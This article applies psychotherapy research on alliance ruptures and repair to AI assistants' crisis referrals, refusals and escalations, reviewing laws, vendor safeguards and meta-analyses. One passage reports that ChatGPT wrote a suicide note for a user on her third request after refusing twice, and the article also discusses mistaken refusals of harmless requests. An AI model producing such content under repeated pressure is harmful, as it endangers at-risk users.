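# Repairing trust after an AI assistant's safety intervention feels like rejection

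## What is a rupture, and when does an assistant's safety intervention cause one?

Many people talk to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about private troubles, sometimes about wanting to die. To prevent harm, the companies that run these assistants design them to decline certain requests, give out the number of a crisis line, or bring in a human. Such a step can be right and still feel to the person like being sent away. Psychotherapy researchers have studied a similar problem for about three decades. They call a strain or break in the relationship between therapist and client a "rupture", and what the therapist does to mend it "repair".

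This invented exchange shows how a rupture can happen with an assistant. For several weeks, a user has talked to an assistant most evenings about a separation and sleeping badly. One night the user writes that it would sometimes be easier not to be alive. The assistant replies that it is sorry the user is in so much pain, and that the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States takes calls and texts at any hour. The user answers, "so you're done with me too".

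The assistant has not ended anything, and it would answer the next message as it answered the last. But the word "too" suggests that the user sees being given the phone number as being left again.

### Alliance, rupture and repair

The alliance, the working relationship between helper and client, has come under strain. *Rupture in a Wicked and Wonderful World* (Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag, 2022) uses Ed Bordin's 1979 account of the alliance, which was meant to fit any school of therapy. In that account, the alliance consists of agreement on the goals of the work, agreement on its tasks, and a bond of mutual trust and respect. In the exchange, all three shift within one message. The user's goal was to be heard, but the assistant's is now to get the user to a trained human. The task has changed from talking here to calling somewhere else. The bond is strained because the user trusted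 the assistant with the hardest thing they had shared yet and received a phone number in reply.

A rupture, on this account, is a disagreement about goals or tasks, or a deterioration in the bond. It can be minor. Muran and colleagues cite Ed Tronick's research, in which parents and infants were out of step as much as 70% of the time, and they treat such mismatches as a normal part of human interaction.

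The signs of rupture can be sorted into two forms. In a confrontation rupture, the person moves against the helper by complaining, criticizing or trying to take control. "So you're done with me too" is a confrontation, though it also expresses hurt. In a withdrawal rupture, the person moves away by going silent, changing the subject, retreating into abstract talk, or grudgingly going along to avoid conflict. The same user might have written "ok thanks, I'll call them", with no intention of calling, and then asked for a pasta recipe. Muran and colleagues interpret withdrawal as an attempt to keep the relationship by not saying what one wants, and confrontation as an attempt to say what one wants even if it harms the relationship. People often combine the two.

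Withdrawal is the harder form to detect in a text chat. A therapist can watch a patient fall silent, but when a user stops sending messages, an assistant has no way to distinguish someone who has put down the phone in despair from someone who is talking to 988.

Repair is whatever the helper does to restore collaboration and the bond. In Muran and colleagues' scheme, it starts with an open or implied acknowledgment of the rupture. The helper may then clarify a misunderstanding, validate a feeling, renegotiate the task or goal, or explore with the client what just happened between them. A reply that acknowledged the invented user's hurt without withdrawing the phone number would be an attempt at repair.

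The terms "alliance" and "rupture" apply only partly to AI assistants. Muran and colleagues hold that patient and therapist produce a rupture together, and they advise therapists to use their own anger, boredom or anxiety to notice one. Nobody can assume that an assistant has such feelings. Applied to software, the terms describe the user's side of the relationship, as far as the user's words reveal it, and imply nothing about whether the assistant feels a bond.

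### The interventions in use

A safety intervention is a step an assistant or human helper takes to prevent harm, whether or not the person wants it. The kinds in use in late 2026 take different things away from the user, so they tend to cause different kinds of rupture.

A hard refusal declines a request openly. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the standard case, in which the company trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, redirect toward safer responses and show local crisis resources. A soft refusal steers the conversation elsewhere or answers only in part. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a version called safe completion, in which the model leaves out the unsafe part of an answer and handles the rest cautiously.

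The same update added "safety summaries", short notes on earlier conversations that ChatGPT may draw on for a limited time when a serious safety concern arises. OpenAI reports that on its current default model the changes improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations. As a side effect, a user may now get a guarded answer because of something they typed in a different chat last week, and if they cannot see the reason for the change in tone, they may imagine one.

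A crisis referral points the person to a crisis line, an emergency service or a professional. ChatGPT, for example, shows a "Help is available" message with details of 988. Such a message can come across as rejection. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, an interview Hepburn published when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was current, the psychiatrist John Torous paraphrased the usual chatbot reply to a suicidal user as "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else."

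Switching models is less visible. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system decides message by message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT tells users which model is active when they ask. Someone who doesn't ask may notice only that a familiar voice has changed. These descriptions date from autumn 2025, and OpenAI has since changed its default model.

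Escalation passes the conversation, or an alert about it, to another system or a human. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which began rolling out in May 2026, lets an adult nominate someone in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to make contact first. A small trained team then reviews the case, which it aims to do in under an hour. If the team agrees that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief notice without any chat details. This design involves an unusual amount of consent, since the user chose the contact and gets a warning. But it can still cause strain before any crisis, because a nominated friend may not accept the invitation, as Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out in Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except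 ChatGPT*, an NPR story from August 2026.

Escalation also depends on the alert being sent. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported in October on tests in which ChatGPT's separate alert system for parents of teenagers did not work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

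The invented user believes the last kind, ending the conversation, has happened. Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end chats in August 2025, as a last resort against persistent abuse or harmful requests. It directs Claude not to use that ability when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, so the assistant in the exchange should stay. Commercial limits have sometimes ended conversations that Claude is told not to end. When Hepburn typed a message about being suicidal into Claude, the reply was a notice that the message limit had been reached.

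### What the law requires

California law now requires some of these steps for companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol on suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, whenever they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

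The statute defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A general assistant that remembers its users plausibly meets this definition, and OpenAI has acted as if such laws apply to it.

In the opening exchange, an assistant covered by the bill had to give the number. The bill leaves the wording, the tone and the rest of the conversation to the operator, and the referral duty does not require the assistant to stop talking. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued, but not what users did next.

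Other states have followed. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve laws require operators to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) is the most relevant to rupture. It requires operators to use clinical best practices to decide what "additional intervention" the chatbot provides when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral. A protocol that repeats the hotline number every time would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

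California went further in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a duty to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and notes that OpenAI supported the measure. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is somewhat looser. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat to a child, it must notify the parent through a linked account and tell the child it has done so, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or both. It may not notify the parent where that would risk serious harm to the child.

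Adam's Law also limits what an assistant may say to regain a child's trust. From July 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is capable of emotion, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. This rules out the most obvious consoling replies to "so you're done with me too". Persistent memory will be off by default for children, except for information needed for their safety, so a chatbot could keep a record of the warning sign but not of the weeks of conversation before it.

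China's rules are more intrusive. They took effect on July 15, 2026, and require a provider that detects suicidal intent to intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). An earlier draft called for a human to take over the conversation. The scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a chat the user thought was private could make matters worse (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Wilcox, in the NPR story, wants trained humans to step into such conversations. The two positions are compatible if the user is warned and consents before the human joins, but a mandatory takeover does not guarantee this.

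### How many people this concerns

The most often quoted official figure is still from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts weekly users at more than one billion. If the rate has held, at least 1.5 million people a week have such conversations on ChatGPT alone.

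The rate may have changed since then. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in measurement method could change the number significantly. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and said that its categories overlap somewhat. People in both groups seem most likely to take a referral as abandonment. None of these figures measures how often safety interventions happen or how often they cause ruptures.

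### Warranted, well delivered, recovered from

A complaint that an assistant handled a safety intervention badly can mean that it should not have intervened, that it intervened clumsily, or that the relationship never recovered. These are separate problems, and we can't tell from the user's distress which one is meant.

Whether an intervention was warranted depends on the risk and on what the user asked for. Refusing a harmless request is a mistaken refusal. Such errors are common when the condition being detected is rare. If 150 of 100,000 users are planning suicide, a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Many cases are unclear even on inspection. Anthropic tests Claude on messages that show clear risk, benign messages such as questions about prevention research, and ambiguous ones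 such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. The evaluation group Transluce, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants, found in August 2026 that newer models had become much better at responding to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide.

Delivering a safety intervention well depends on wording, timing and attention to the person's state. Experts do not fully agree on what this looks like. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They also judged that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in hard conversations about self-harm and suicide. These ratings cover only the assistant's reply, so a user may still stop using the assistant after a reply that a clinician rated highly.

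Recovery can be judged only by what happens afterwards, and a relationship that looks intact can be misleading. The NPR story concerns Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that included 988. The referral was warranted, but her mother and the psychologist Ursula Whiteside thought it was delivered poorly. Her mother thought the bullet points were easy to ignore, and Whiteside said a clinician would have asked about the thoughts first and explored why Rottenberg was not telling her therapist. Yet Rottenberg kept confiding in ChatGPT, and the log runs to nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT twice refused to write her suicide note, but wrote one when she asked a third time.

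## Do patients do better when ruptures in therapy are repaired?

On average, patients whose ruptures are repaired tend to finish therapy in better shape than patients whose ruptures are not. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found a roughly moderate link. It is much less certain that the repair causes the better outcome, because most of the evidence is correlational. In a study that followed more than a thousand patients from session to session, patients were no better off at the session after a repaired rupture than after an unrepaired one.

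### How large the link is

Research on repair grew out of a broader finding that patients with a better alliance tend to have better outcomes. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, pooled 295 independent studies with about 30,000 patients and found a correlation of r = .278, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means the alliance does not help predict the outcome and 1 means it predicts the outcome perfectly. Squaring r shows that about 8% of the variation in outcomes is associated with variation in the alliance, so most of it is due to other factors. The estimate is unusually stable, as earlier meta-analyses going back to 1991 found correlations between .21 and .28.

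The link also holds in remote therapy. Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of r = .275 in 23 samples of clients treated over the internet or by email, video or phone. Most of these clients were in internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which works on a patient's thoughts and habits.

Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter carried out the first meta-analysis of repair in *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2011). They found only three usable studies, with 148 patients in total. Across these studies, having had a rupture-repair episode correlated with doing well at r = .24. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from .09 to .39. The correlations in the individual studies were .19 among 79 patients with depression, .26 among 44 with personality disorders, and .39 among 25 with avoidant or obsessive-compulsive personality disorder.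 Only the last and smallest study reached statistical significance on its own.

In 2018 the same group published a larger meta-analysis, covering 11 studies and 1,314 patients. Eubanks, Muran and Safran give the results in a 2019 book chapter, also titled *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*. The correlation between repair and outcome was r = .29, with an interval from .10 to .47. They also express this as d = .62, where d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. If outcomes in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a d of .62 means that about 73% of the patients with repaired ruptures did better than the average patient in the comparison group. That figure would be 50% if the groups did not differ. A randomly chosen patient with a repaired rupture would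 do better than a randomly chosen patient from the comparison group about two times in three.

The interval is wide, though. The 73% would be about 58% at the lower end and about 86% at the upper end. Taken at face value, the finding is consistent with anything from a slight advantage to a large one.

Neither meta-analysis tested whether ruptures themselves go with worse outcomes. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (July 2026) did so in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* and found r = −.21, so patients with more or stronger ruptures tended to do worse. The evidence is thin, because 23 of the 27 studies that met their other criteria did not report the number they needed, which left four studies and 301 clients. Two thirds of the 18 pooled correlations came from a single study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder. In that study, more ruptures late in treatment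 went with worse borderline symptoms but better social functioning. Babl and colleagues did not test whether repairing ruptures changes this association.

| Meta-analysis | Linked to outcome | Studies | People | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flückiger and colleagues | Quality of the alliance | 295 | about 30,000 | .278 |
| Safran and colleagues | Rupture followed by repair | 3 | 148 | .24 |
| Eubanks and colleagues | Rupture followed by repair | 11 | 1,314 | .29 |
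| Babl and colleagues | Ruptures | 4 | 301 | −.21 |

### How researchers detect a rupture

Figures for rupture and repair depend on how researchers decide that a rupture took place. The easiest way is to take the alliance questionnaires that patients already fill in after sessions and look for a sudden fall in the score followed by a recovery. The rules vary from study to study. Safran and colleagues describe one study that counted a fall of at least one point as a rupture, and counted the rupture as repaired if the score climbed back to within a quarter of a point of its old level in three to five sessions. Another required a fall as large as the typical spread of scores in its whole sample.

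Researchers can also ask patients and therapists about ruptures directly. In the Post-Session Questionnaire, each separately reports whether there was any tension, misunderstanding, conflict or disagreement between them, and how strong it was.

The most laborious method is to have observers code recordings of sessions. Coders using the Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS) mark seven signs of withdrawal, seven of confrontation and ten repair strategies, as Schenk, Fürer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders*.

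Rupture counts depend heavily on the method used. *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher* (Muran, 2017), a critical review by someone who helped build the field, lists eight studies based on patients' reports, with rupture rates between 25% and 68% of cases. In the same table, the share of cases with a repair ranges from 15% to 81%. Observers report far more ruptures than patients do. Using the 3RS and a similar coding system, they found signs of withdrawal in every session, and signs of confrontation in 91% of sessions with the 3RS and 43% with the other system.

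In a study that Safran and colleagues describe, five patients reported ruptures in 42% of their 151 sessions, while judges who read the transcripts found them in 77%. The two sets of reports were not significantly associated, which suggests that the judges were not simply more sensitive, with patients reporting only the worst of the same ruptures. In another study, therapists reported a rupture in 43% of sessions and patients in 19%.

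Some patients may not notice a rupture, and others may not want to mention it. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* is a case study of a man, L., who got worse in therapy. After the third session his ratings of the alliance were almost perfect, and he never reported a rupture. His therapist reported one in each of the first three sessions and noted that L. kept going off on tangents. Muran asks whether alliance questionnaires measure alliance or compliance, since in an early study patients who tended to be friendly and submissive gave higher ratings. A user who types "ok thanks, I'll call them" without meaning it might likewise report on a questionnaire that everything was fine.

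*Reevaluating ruptures and repairs in alliance* (2020) concludes that a drop in alliance scores from the end of one session to the end of the next is not a valid measure of a rupture as most theories define it. In three clinical trials with 104 patients in all, researchers measured the alliance both before and after each session. Scores tended to rise during sessions and fall between them, so a drop from the end of one session to the end of the next did not reliably show that something had gone wrong during the session. Such drops did not reliably predict outcomes either.

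This weakens the 2011 meta-analysis, because all three of its studies inferred ruptures from changing scores. The method also counts a rupture as repaired only if the patient's score recovers, so patients with repaired ruptures have the better alliance afterwards by definition. Some of the link between repair and outcome may therefore be the already known link between alliance and outcome, which is about the same size. Both objections apply less to the 2018 meta-analysis, since it mixed direct and indirect measures. Schenk and colleagues note that its result did not depend on the type of instrument.

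### What the repaired cases were compared with

According to their abstract, Eubanks and colleagues compared patients who had rupture-repair episodes with patients whose ruptures were not repaired. An independent summary of the meta-analysis, Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018), describes the comparison group as patients with "unresolved ruptures or no ruptures". It also raises the possibility that going through a rupture and its repair helps people more than never having a rupture.

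The two descriptions support different claims. If everyone in the comparison had a rupture, the finding is about what a helper gains by repairing one. If many had no rupture, the finding is partly about whether patients do better with a repaired rupture than with none.

At least some of the older studies made the mixed comparison. Safran and colleagues correlated outcome with the presence of a rupture-repair episode, so patients without an episode could have had an unrepaired rupture or no rupture at all. For the study of 25 patients, Muran lists ruptures in 68% of cases and repairs in 56%, so 17 patients had a rupture, and 14 of those ruptures were repaired. Of the 11 patients without a repair, eight had shown no rupture and only three had an unrepaired one. The study's correlation of .39, the highest in that meta-analysis, therefore comes mainly from comparing patients whose ruptures were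 repaired with patients who had no detectable rupture.

Theorists disagree about why patients might do better when ruptures are repaired. Repair might do patients good in itself, for instance by showing someone who expects rejection that a relationship can survive a quarrel. Or it might only prevent the damage that an unrepaired rupture would do. Comparing patients whose ruptures were repaired with patients whose ruptures weren't cannot separate these explanations, because both predict the same gap in outcomes. When someone has already taken a crisis referral as rejection, the helper only has to decide whether to attempt a repair or leave things as they are. Which explanation is right makes little difference to that decision, as long as repair is what causes the gap.

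### Does repair cause the improvement?

Patients' progress could affect ruptures and repairs, rather than the other way around. A patient who is sleeping better and feels more hopeful will find it easier to forgive a clumsy remark, while one who is getting nowhere has more reason to quarrel with the therapist. Babl and colleagues raise this possibility about their own result. Most of the studies they pooled did not track whether the ruptures or the poor progress came first, so poor progress may have led to ruptures.

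The 2018 result varies with timing in a way that fits this worry. Schenk and colleagues report that the correlation between repair and outcome was .13, and not statistically significant, when researchers assessed ruptures in early sessions, but .38 when they assessed the whole course of treatment. They find this encouraging because they think early sessions mostly reflect how a patient relates to people in general, while later ones reflect the relationship that has developed with this therapist. But ratings over a whole treatment also pick up improvement that has already happened, which could make repairs easier. Flückiger and colleagues found a smaller difference for the alliance itself, which correlated with outcome at .22 when rated early and .30 when rated late. They point out that measurements taken close together in time usually correlate more strongly.

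Patients also differ before therapy starts. In the study of 25 patients, those with more severe personality problems at intake had fewer rupture-repair episodes. Severity might therefore explain both why some patients did not repair ruptures and why they did not recover. Few of the studies reviewed by Schenk and colleagues controlled for such differences.

A third explanation is that the same person often rates both the relationship and the result, and someone in a good mood may rate everything highly. In one study in Babl and colleagues' meta-analysis, every correlation was between one person's ratings of ruptures and that same person's ratings of outcome. But a different study in the meta-analysis compared therapists' reports of ruptures with patients' reports of symptoms, and its correlation was −.32, as strong as most of the others.

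Researchers who think the alliance does affect outcomes have answered these objections, mostly with data on the alliance in general. Flückiger and colleagues found an average correlation between alliance and outcome of .25 when clients rated the alliance and .22 when outside observers did. The correlation was .23 for outcomes such as dropout, days of sobriety and readmission to hospital, which don't depend on how a patient feels about the therapist that day. If the patient's mood explained most of the correlation, the second and third figures should have been much lower than the first.

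To test whether the link merely reflected patients who were improving anyway, they used 66 studies that reported it both with and without adjusting for other factors, such as severity at intake and early progress. The correlation fell from .25 to .22, which was not a statistically significant change. Critics can still object that researchers adjust only for the factors they thought to measure.

There is also evidence that therapists themselves make a difference, regardless of which patients they get. In *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (2021), an index of how much the therapist contributes to the alliance helped explain the strength of the alliance-outcome link, even after the analysis accounted for who rated what, research design and personality disorders. These findings make it harder to dismiss the alliance as a side effect of getting better. They offer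 much less support for the benefits of repair, which has been tested in fewer studies and with weaker controls.

### From one session to the next

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing each patient's sessions with one another. This shows whether a patient is worse off after a session with a rupture than after other sessions, rather than whether people with many ruptures fare worse than people with few. Anything stable about the patient, such as personality or severity at intake, is the same across the sessions, so it can't explain a difference between them. This comparison also suits the theory of repair, which is mainly about what happens to a patient after a particular rupture.

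Rubel, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues (2018) studied ruptures in *Session-to-Session Effects of Alliance Ruptures in Outpatient CBT*, using records of 1,210 patients and 147 therapists at an outpatient clinic, with treatment averaging 35 sessions. They describe it as the first such study. After each session, patients and therapists rated any tension, misunderstanding, conflict or disagreement they had felt, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("constantly"). Anything above 1 counted as a rupture. Patients who reported one then rated how far it had been resolved by the end of the session. About half of the patients (614) reported at least one rupture during treatment.

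After a session with a rupture, patients had worse symptoms at the start of the next session and a weaker alliance at the end of it. But neither the degree of repair that patients reported nor the intensity of the rupture predicted either outcome. Rubel and colleagues had expected repaired ruptures to be followed by lower symptoms and a stronger alliance.

This is the most direct test of the causal claim in the literature covered here, and it did not support the claim. There are three reasons not to treat this result as final. The threshold for a rupture was low, so many of the ruptures may have been too slight to need much repair. A single question at the end of a session is a crude measure of whether a rupture was resolved, especially if the patient would rather not say. The test also covered only one session to the next, while one study in the 2011 meta-analysis allowed up to five sessions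 for a repair to show.

Another result from the same data suggests that repair may happen during the next session. When patient and therapist had both noticed the rupture, the patient's symptoms at the next session were worse than when only one of them had, perhaps because these were the bigger ruptures. But the alliance suffered less. Patients rated their symptoms before the next session and the alliance after it, so a therapist who knew about the rupture had a whole session to address it. Rubel and colleagues had predicted this pattern for that reason. It does not prove that the therapists repaired anything, but it suggests that a rupture harms the relationship more when the helper misses it.

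Later results are mixed. In a much smaller study, observers used the 3RS to code four sessions from each of 56 CBT patients, and repair did change how withdrawal ruptures affected the alliance. Schenk and colleagues describe a less encouraging study of patients with borderline personality disorder. Among those who did not recover, withdrawal tended to persist from session to session, regardless of how well it had been resolved in the previous session.

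### Repair and staying in therapy

Studies that follow patients over time cannot rule out every other influence that changes from week to week, such as a bad month at work. Random assignment could, but Flückiger and colleagues argue that it is ethically and conceptually impossible here, since nobody can assign patients to have a poor relationship with their therapist. The same objection would apply to randomly choosing patients whose ruptures would be left unrepaired.

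Researchers can, however, randomize the kind of therapy. In a small trial, Safran and colleagues identified patients whose therapy seemed to be failing and offered them a switch. They randomly assigned those who accepted to either a therapy built around repairing ruptures or another standard treatment. Patients in the repair-focused therapy were significantly more likely to stay in treatment. This is better evidence of cause than any of the correlations, though the therapies differed in more than how they handled ruptures. Muran recalls that the team wanted to run a larger trial with the same design, but the official in charge at the US National Institute of Mental Health was not encouraging. Researchers have also tested repair indirectly by training therapists in it, but the 2018 meta-analysis found no significant benefit for patients from this training (r = .11).

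The trial's result concerns staying in treatment, and other evidence on dropout is consistent with it. *Dropout and therapeutic alliance* (2010), a meta-analysis of 11 studies with 1,301 participants, found that clients with weaker alliances were more likely to drop out (d = .55). In a study of 128 patients with personality disorders, repair in the first six sessions correlated with staying in treatment (r = .29).

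Muran thinks repair is probably both a precondition for change and a way of changing in its own right. As a precondition, repair would keep the person in therapy long enough for something else to help. That would explain how it could improve retention and still show no effect on symptoms a week later. This role is also the more relevant one for an AI assistant that has just given someone a crisis line's number, because the assistant's aim in that message is for the person to keep talking or make the call, not to cure them.

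But attempts at repair do not always keep patients in therapy. Schenk and colleagues studied ten adolescents with borderline personality disorder and found more ruptures per session among those who dropped out, although therapists had used repair strategies for the same proportion of ruptures in both groups. Evidence on young people is scarce. *Alliance rupture–repair and treatment outcome in youth psychotherapy* (2025), a systematic review, found only six studies to include.

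## How do therapists repair a rupture, and does training them help?

Therapists repair a rupture in two main ways. They can deal with the immediate problem, for example by clearing up a misunderstanding or dropping a task the client dislikes, or they can talk with the client about what happened between them. Experts advise validating the client's experience before trying to change anything about them. Training in these skills changes how therapists behave in sessions, but it is unclear whether it improves results for their clients.

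### Ten repair strategies

The 2015 version of the 3RS coding scheme lists ten things a therapist may do about a rupture. In the invented examples below, a therapist has asked a client to keep a daily diary of her moods. The client hasn't kept it, and she goes quiet when the therapist brings it up.

| Strategy | What the therapist might say | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify a misunderstanding | "I asked because I wondered if the diary was any use, not to check up on you." | Immediate |
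| Change the task or goal | "Let's drop the diary and go through your week together here." | Immediate |
| Explain the task or give a reason for it | "The diary could show us what happens just before your mood drops." | Immediate |
| Redirect or refocus the client | "Could we go back to what you were saying about Tuesday?" | Immediate |
| Validate the client's defensiveness | "If I seemed to be marking your homework, I can see why you'd go quiet." | Either |
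| Acknowledge one's own part in the rupture | "I sounded like a schoolteacher just then, and I'm sorry." | Either |
| Invite the client to share thoughts or feelings about the therapist or the therapy | "What was it like when I brought up the diary?" | Exploratory |
| Disclose one's own experience of the exchange | "I notice I'm being very careful with my words today." | Exploratory |
| Link the rupture to a pattern between client and therapist | "Something like this happened last month, when I suggested the breathing exercise." | Exploratory |
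| Link the rupture to the client's other relationships | "Do you go quiet like this when your mother asks you for things?" | Exploratory |

Immediate repair gets the work of therapy going again. Exploratory repair, which most researchers call "expressive", makes the rupture the topic for a while. Two strategies don't fit neatly into either group. Muran lists validation as immediate, whereas Babl, Eubanks and Goldfried (2024), in *A 21st Century Principle-Based Training Approach to Psychotherapy*, list it as exploratory. Training slides from the European Society for the Study of Personality Disorders (ESSPD, 2025) list acknowledging one's own contribution in both groups. An apology can either close the matter or open a conversation about it, so the grouping depends largely on what comes next.

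### Dealing with the immediate problem

An immediate repair may take only two turns of conversation, in which the client objects and the therapist explains or validates. In *Renegotiating tasks or goals as rupture repair*, Muran, Eubanks and colleagues (2022) suggest that even this short exchange can do lasting good, because a client who expects nobody to understand them finds that the therapist does.

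Changing a task usually takes more negotiation. With comments from a panel of 12 CBT experts, the team described three approaches. The therapist may notice that a patient is reluctant to do an exercise and alter it without discussing why. Or the therapist may ask what got in the way and work out a change with the patient. In one example, a patient has not kept a written record of her thoughts because "I already know what I'm thinking", so she and the therapist devise a version that makes more sense to her. Or the therapist may hear out the objection, explain the task's purpose better, and agree with the patient to keep it.

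The team then compared this scheme with videotapes of 12 sessions from six patients with personality disorders, recorded during a trial in the 1990s. Many of the predicted steps appeared, but often in a different order, because therapists combined strategies. The researchers had picked cases in which the alliance dipped and then recovered, so the study shows what therapists did in those cases, but not whether something else would have worked as well.

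Muran and colleagues also warn against mistaking agreement for repair. In their view, good collaboration can include respectful disagreement, and superficial, deferential agreement does not count as collaboration.

### Talking about what just happened

The main tool of exploratory repair is metacommunication, which means talking about the conversation as it happens. For example, a therapist might say, "You've gone quiet since I mentioned the diary." Muran and Safran took the idea from the psychologist Donald Kiesler. Metacommunication requires therapists to pay attention to their own reactions as well as the client's, because both are part of the interaction.

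In the 1990s, Safran and Muran worked out a model of how such a repair unfolds. It has four stages:

1. The therapist draws attention to the sign of a rupture.
2. Therapist and client explore how the client experienced it. The therapist helps the client turn mixed messages, such as a hedged complaint or hurt that comes out as anger, into clearer ones.
3. If the client backs away from the subject, they explore what makes it hard to talk about.
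4. The client expresses an underlying need, and the therapist recognizes it.

Muran gives an example based on a real session. A young woman arrives excited about a recent Super Bowl half-time show in which the singer M.I.A. raised her middle finger. Her therapist says he didn't know about it. "You just don't care about the things that matter… to me," she replies. He tries to understand, but she cuts him off with a firm "no!" After an anxious silence, he says, "I'm really hesitant to say anything right now." He draws attention to the rupture by describing his own state instead of hers.

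When she pulls back, the therapist sets the complaint aside for now and asks what she is experiencing. She says she is anxious about how he might react to her anger. He acknowledges that he has disappointed her and encourages her to say more about the anxiety. She is embarrassed, and afraid that he will reject her for speaking so strongly.

Eventually he goes back to her disappointment. She tells him that he sometimes fails to recognize what is important to her and doesn't take her seriously enough. She then marvels at M.I.A.'s "audacity" and says that she both wants and is afraid to be "an empowered woman". The therapist recognizes this conflict and how it may have just played out between them, and she appears to agree. In Muran's account, the therapist never defends himself, although he could easily have defended not having seen a half-time show.

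During the repair of a confrontation rupture, the client typically moves from anger to hurt and disappointment, and then to vulnerability and a need for care. After a withdrawal rupture, the client typically voices negative feelings more and more clearly and finally stands up for what they want. Not every repair gets that far, but Muran and colleagues think clients can find any exploration of a rupture meaningful.

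When a patient withdraws, the therapist may have little to go on except a feeling that something is wrong. In the 2011 version of *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*, Safran and colleagues describe Liz, a 26-year-old with a history of depression and of relationships with domineering men. She talked about important matters and never complained about the therapy, but she did not seem emotionally involved, and her therapist noticed that he kept asking concrete questions to keep things running smoothly. He told her this, and when she asked what he thought, he said that each of them was asking the other to take the lead. She answered that he was in charge because he was the doctor. It turned out that she wanted to know exactly what he expected so that she would not disappoint him. In the next session, she began to talk about submitting to men in the same way.

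The evidence for the stage model is thin. Safran and Muran tested it on 16 sessions from eight cases, and Muran calls the lack of a larger study a long-standing regret. Several other groups have since found value in acknowledging and exploring ruptures, but they studied even fewer cases. One study of CBT instead supported recognizing the rupture without naming it, then changing the task.

Exploring a rupture can also make it worse. *Testing the alliance rupture repair model on two cases* (2026) compared a successful and an unsuccessful repair in short-term psychodynamic therapy, which looks for the unconscious conflicts behind a patient's problems. Exploration was particularly effective in the successful case, but seemed to worsen the rupture in the other. The therapist in the successful case showed more acceptance, validation and curiosity, and in both cases these qualities accompanied moments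 of repair. The study concludes that exploration works only when it builds on these qualities. Two cases are far too few to establish that, but a much larger survey of therapists also suggests it.

### What experts advise

Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018), in *Clinical Consensus Strategies to Repair Ruptures in the Therapeutic Alliance*, collected the views of therapists from different schools in three phases. First, 69 therapists submitted descriptions of ruptures. Next, 177 therapists wrote how they would respond, and the researchers identified the strategies in their answers. Finally, 134 experts nominated by their peers rated how effective each strategy would be. About 22 experts rated each situation.

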